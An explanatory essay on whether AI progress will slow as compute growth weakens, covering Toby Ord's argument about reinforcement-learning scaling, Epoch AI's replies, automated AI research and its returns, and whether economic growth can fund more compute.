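Epoch AI expects that if the leading developers run out of room to increase their share, their compute growth will slow and the main physical trend behind AI progress will weaken. The philosopher Toby Ord made a firmer prediction in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" because a lot of new compute was still about to arrive.

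Ord's reasons concern how developers use compute more than how much they can get. Recent gains have come largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument, this training mainly helps models make use of longer outputs, and matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer takes 10,000 times as much of this training. If compute grows 4× a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years, and at 2.5× a year it takes ten. Developers can let models give longer answers instead, but these cost money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once.

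Epoch AI replies that the cost of an answer at a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The reply weakens the argument about cost more than the prediction itself, since falling costs partly depend on the same hardware and algorithmic progress that might slow. Ord adds that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so benchmark scores may keep rising while progress on other work is slower. That would make a slowdown harder to see in the usual measures.

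### Could AI-assisted research make up the difference?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow the horizon's growth somewhat. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up that growth.

Researchers at the leading developers use AI heavily. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. But this spending doesn't show how much the agents add to research output, and the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A month later, Epoch AI published a test of six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees. Models can speed up research well before they meet such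 a standard, but they can't yet replace the researchers.

Whether automated research would accelerate depends on its returns. If doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*, progress can keep accelerating when *r* is greater than 1, because each improvement in the AI researchers speeds up research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Published estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above it. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume algorithmic progress of 3× a year and would be higher if the true rate were 10×. They would be lower if much of that progress came from larger training runs instead of research. Epoch AI thinks compute would probably hold back a runaway acceleration, though it puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year at about 15%.

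*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how tightly compute could limit progress in an extreme case. With training compute *T* and algorithms of quality *A*, capability is *A* × *T* as long as *A* is below *T*, and never exceeds *T*². Automated researchers could keep raising *A*, but once it reached *T*, capability would stop growing until the developer had more compute. If better training data drive most of the gains, the limit could be much looser.

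### Could economic growth pay for more compute?

The other hope is that AI earns enough to keep the buildout accelerating. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and compute produces better AI. The surge in OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 is good evidence that this loop works at its present size, but weaker evidence about whether chip supply can keep up.

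Over a longer period the loop also needs a larger economy. Sustaining 4× growth in new capacity takes spending growth of about 3.1× a year. Suppose AI raised world economic growth from 3% to 10% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. After five years, the economy would be 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been. AI spending on this path would reach any given share of world output only

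ln 1.4 ÷ ln 3.1 ≈ 0.3 years

later, or about four months. To keep AI's share of the economy constant, world output would itself have to triple every year.
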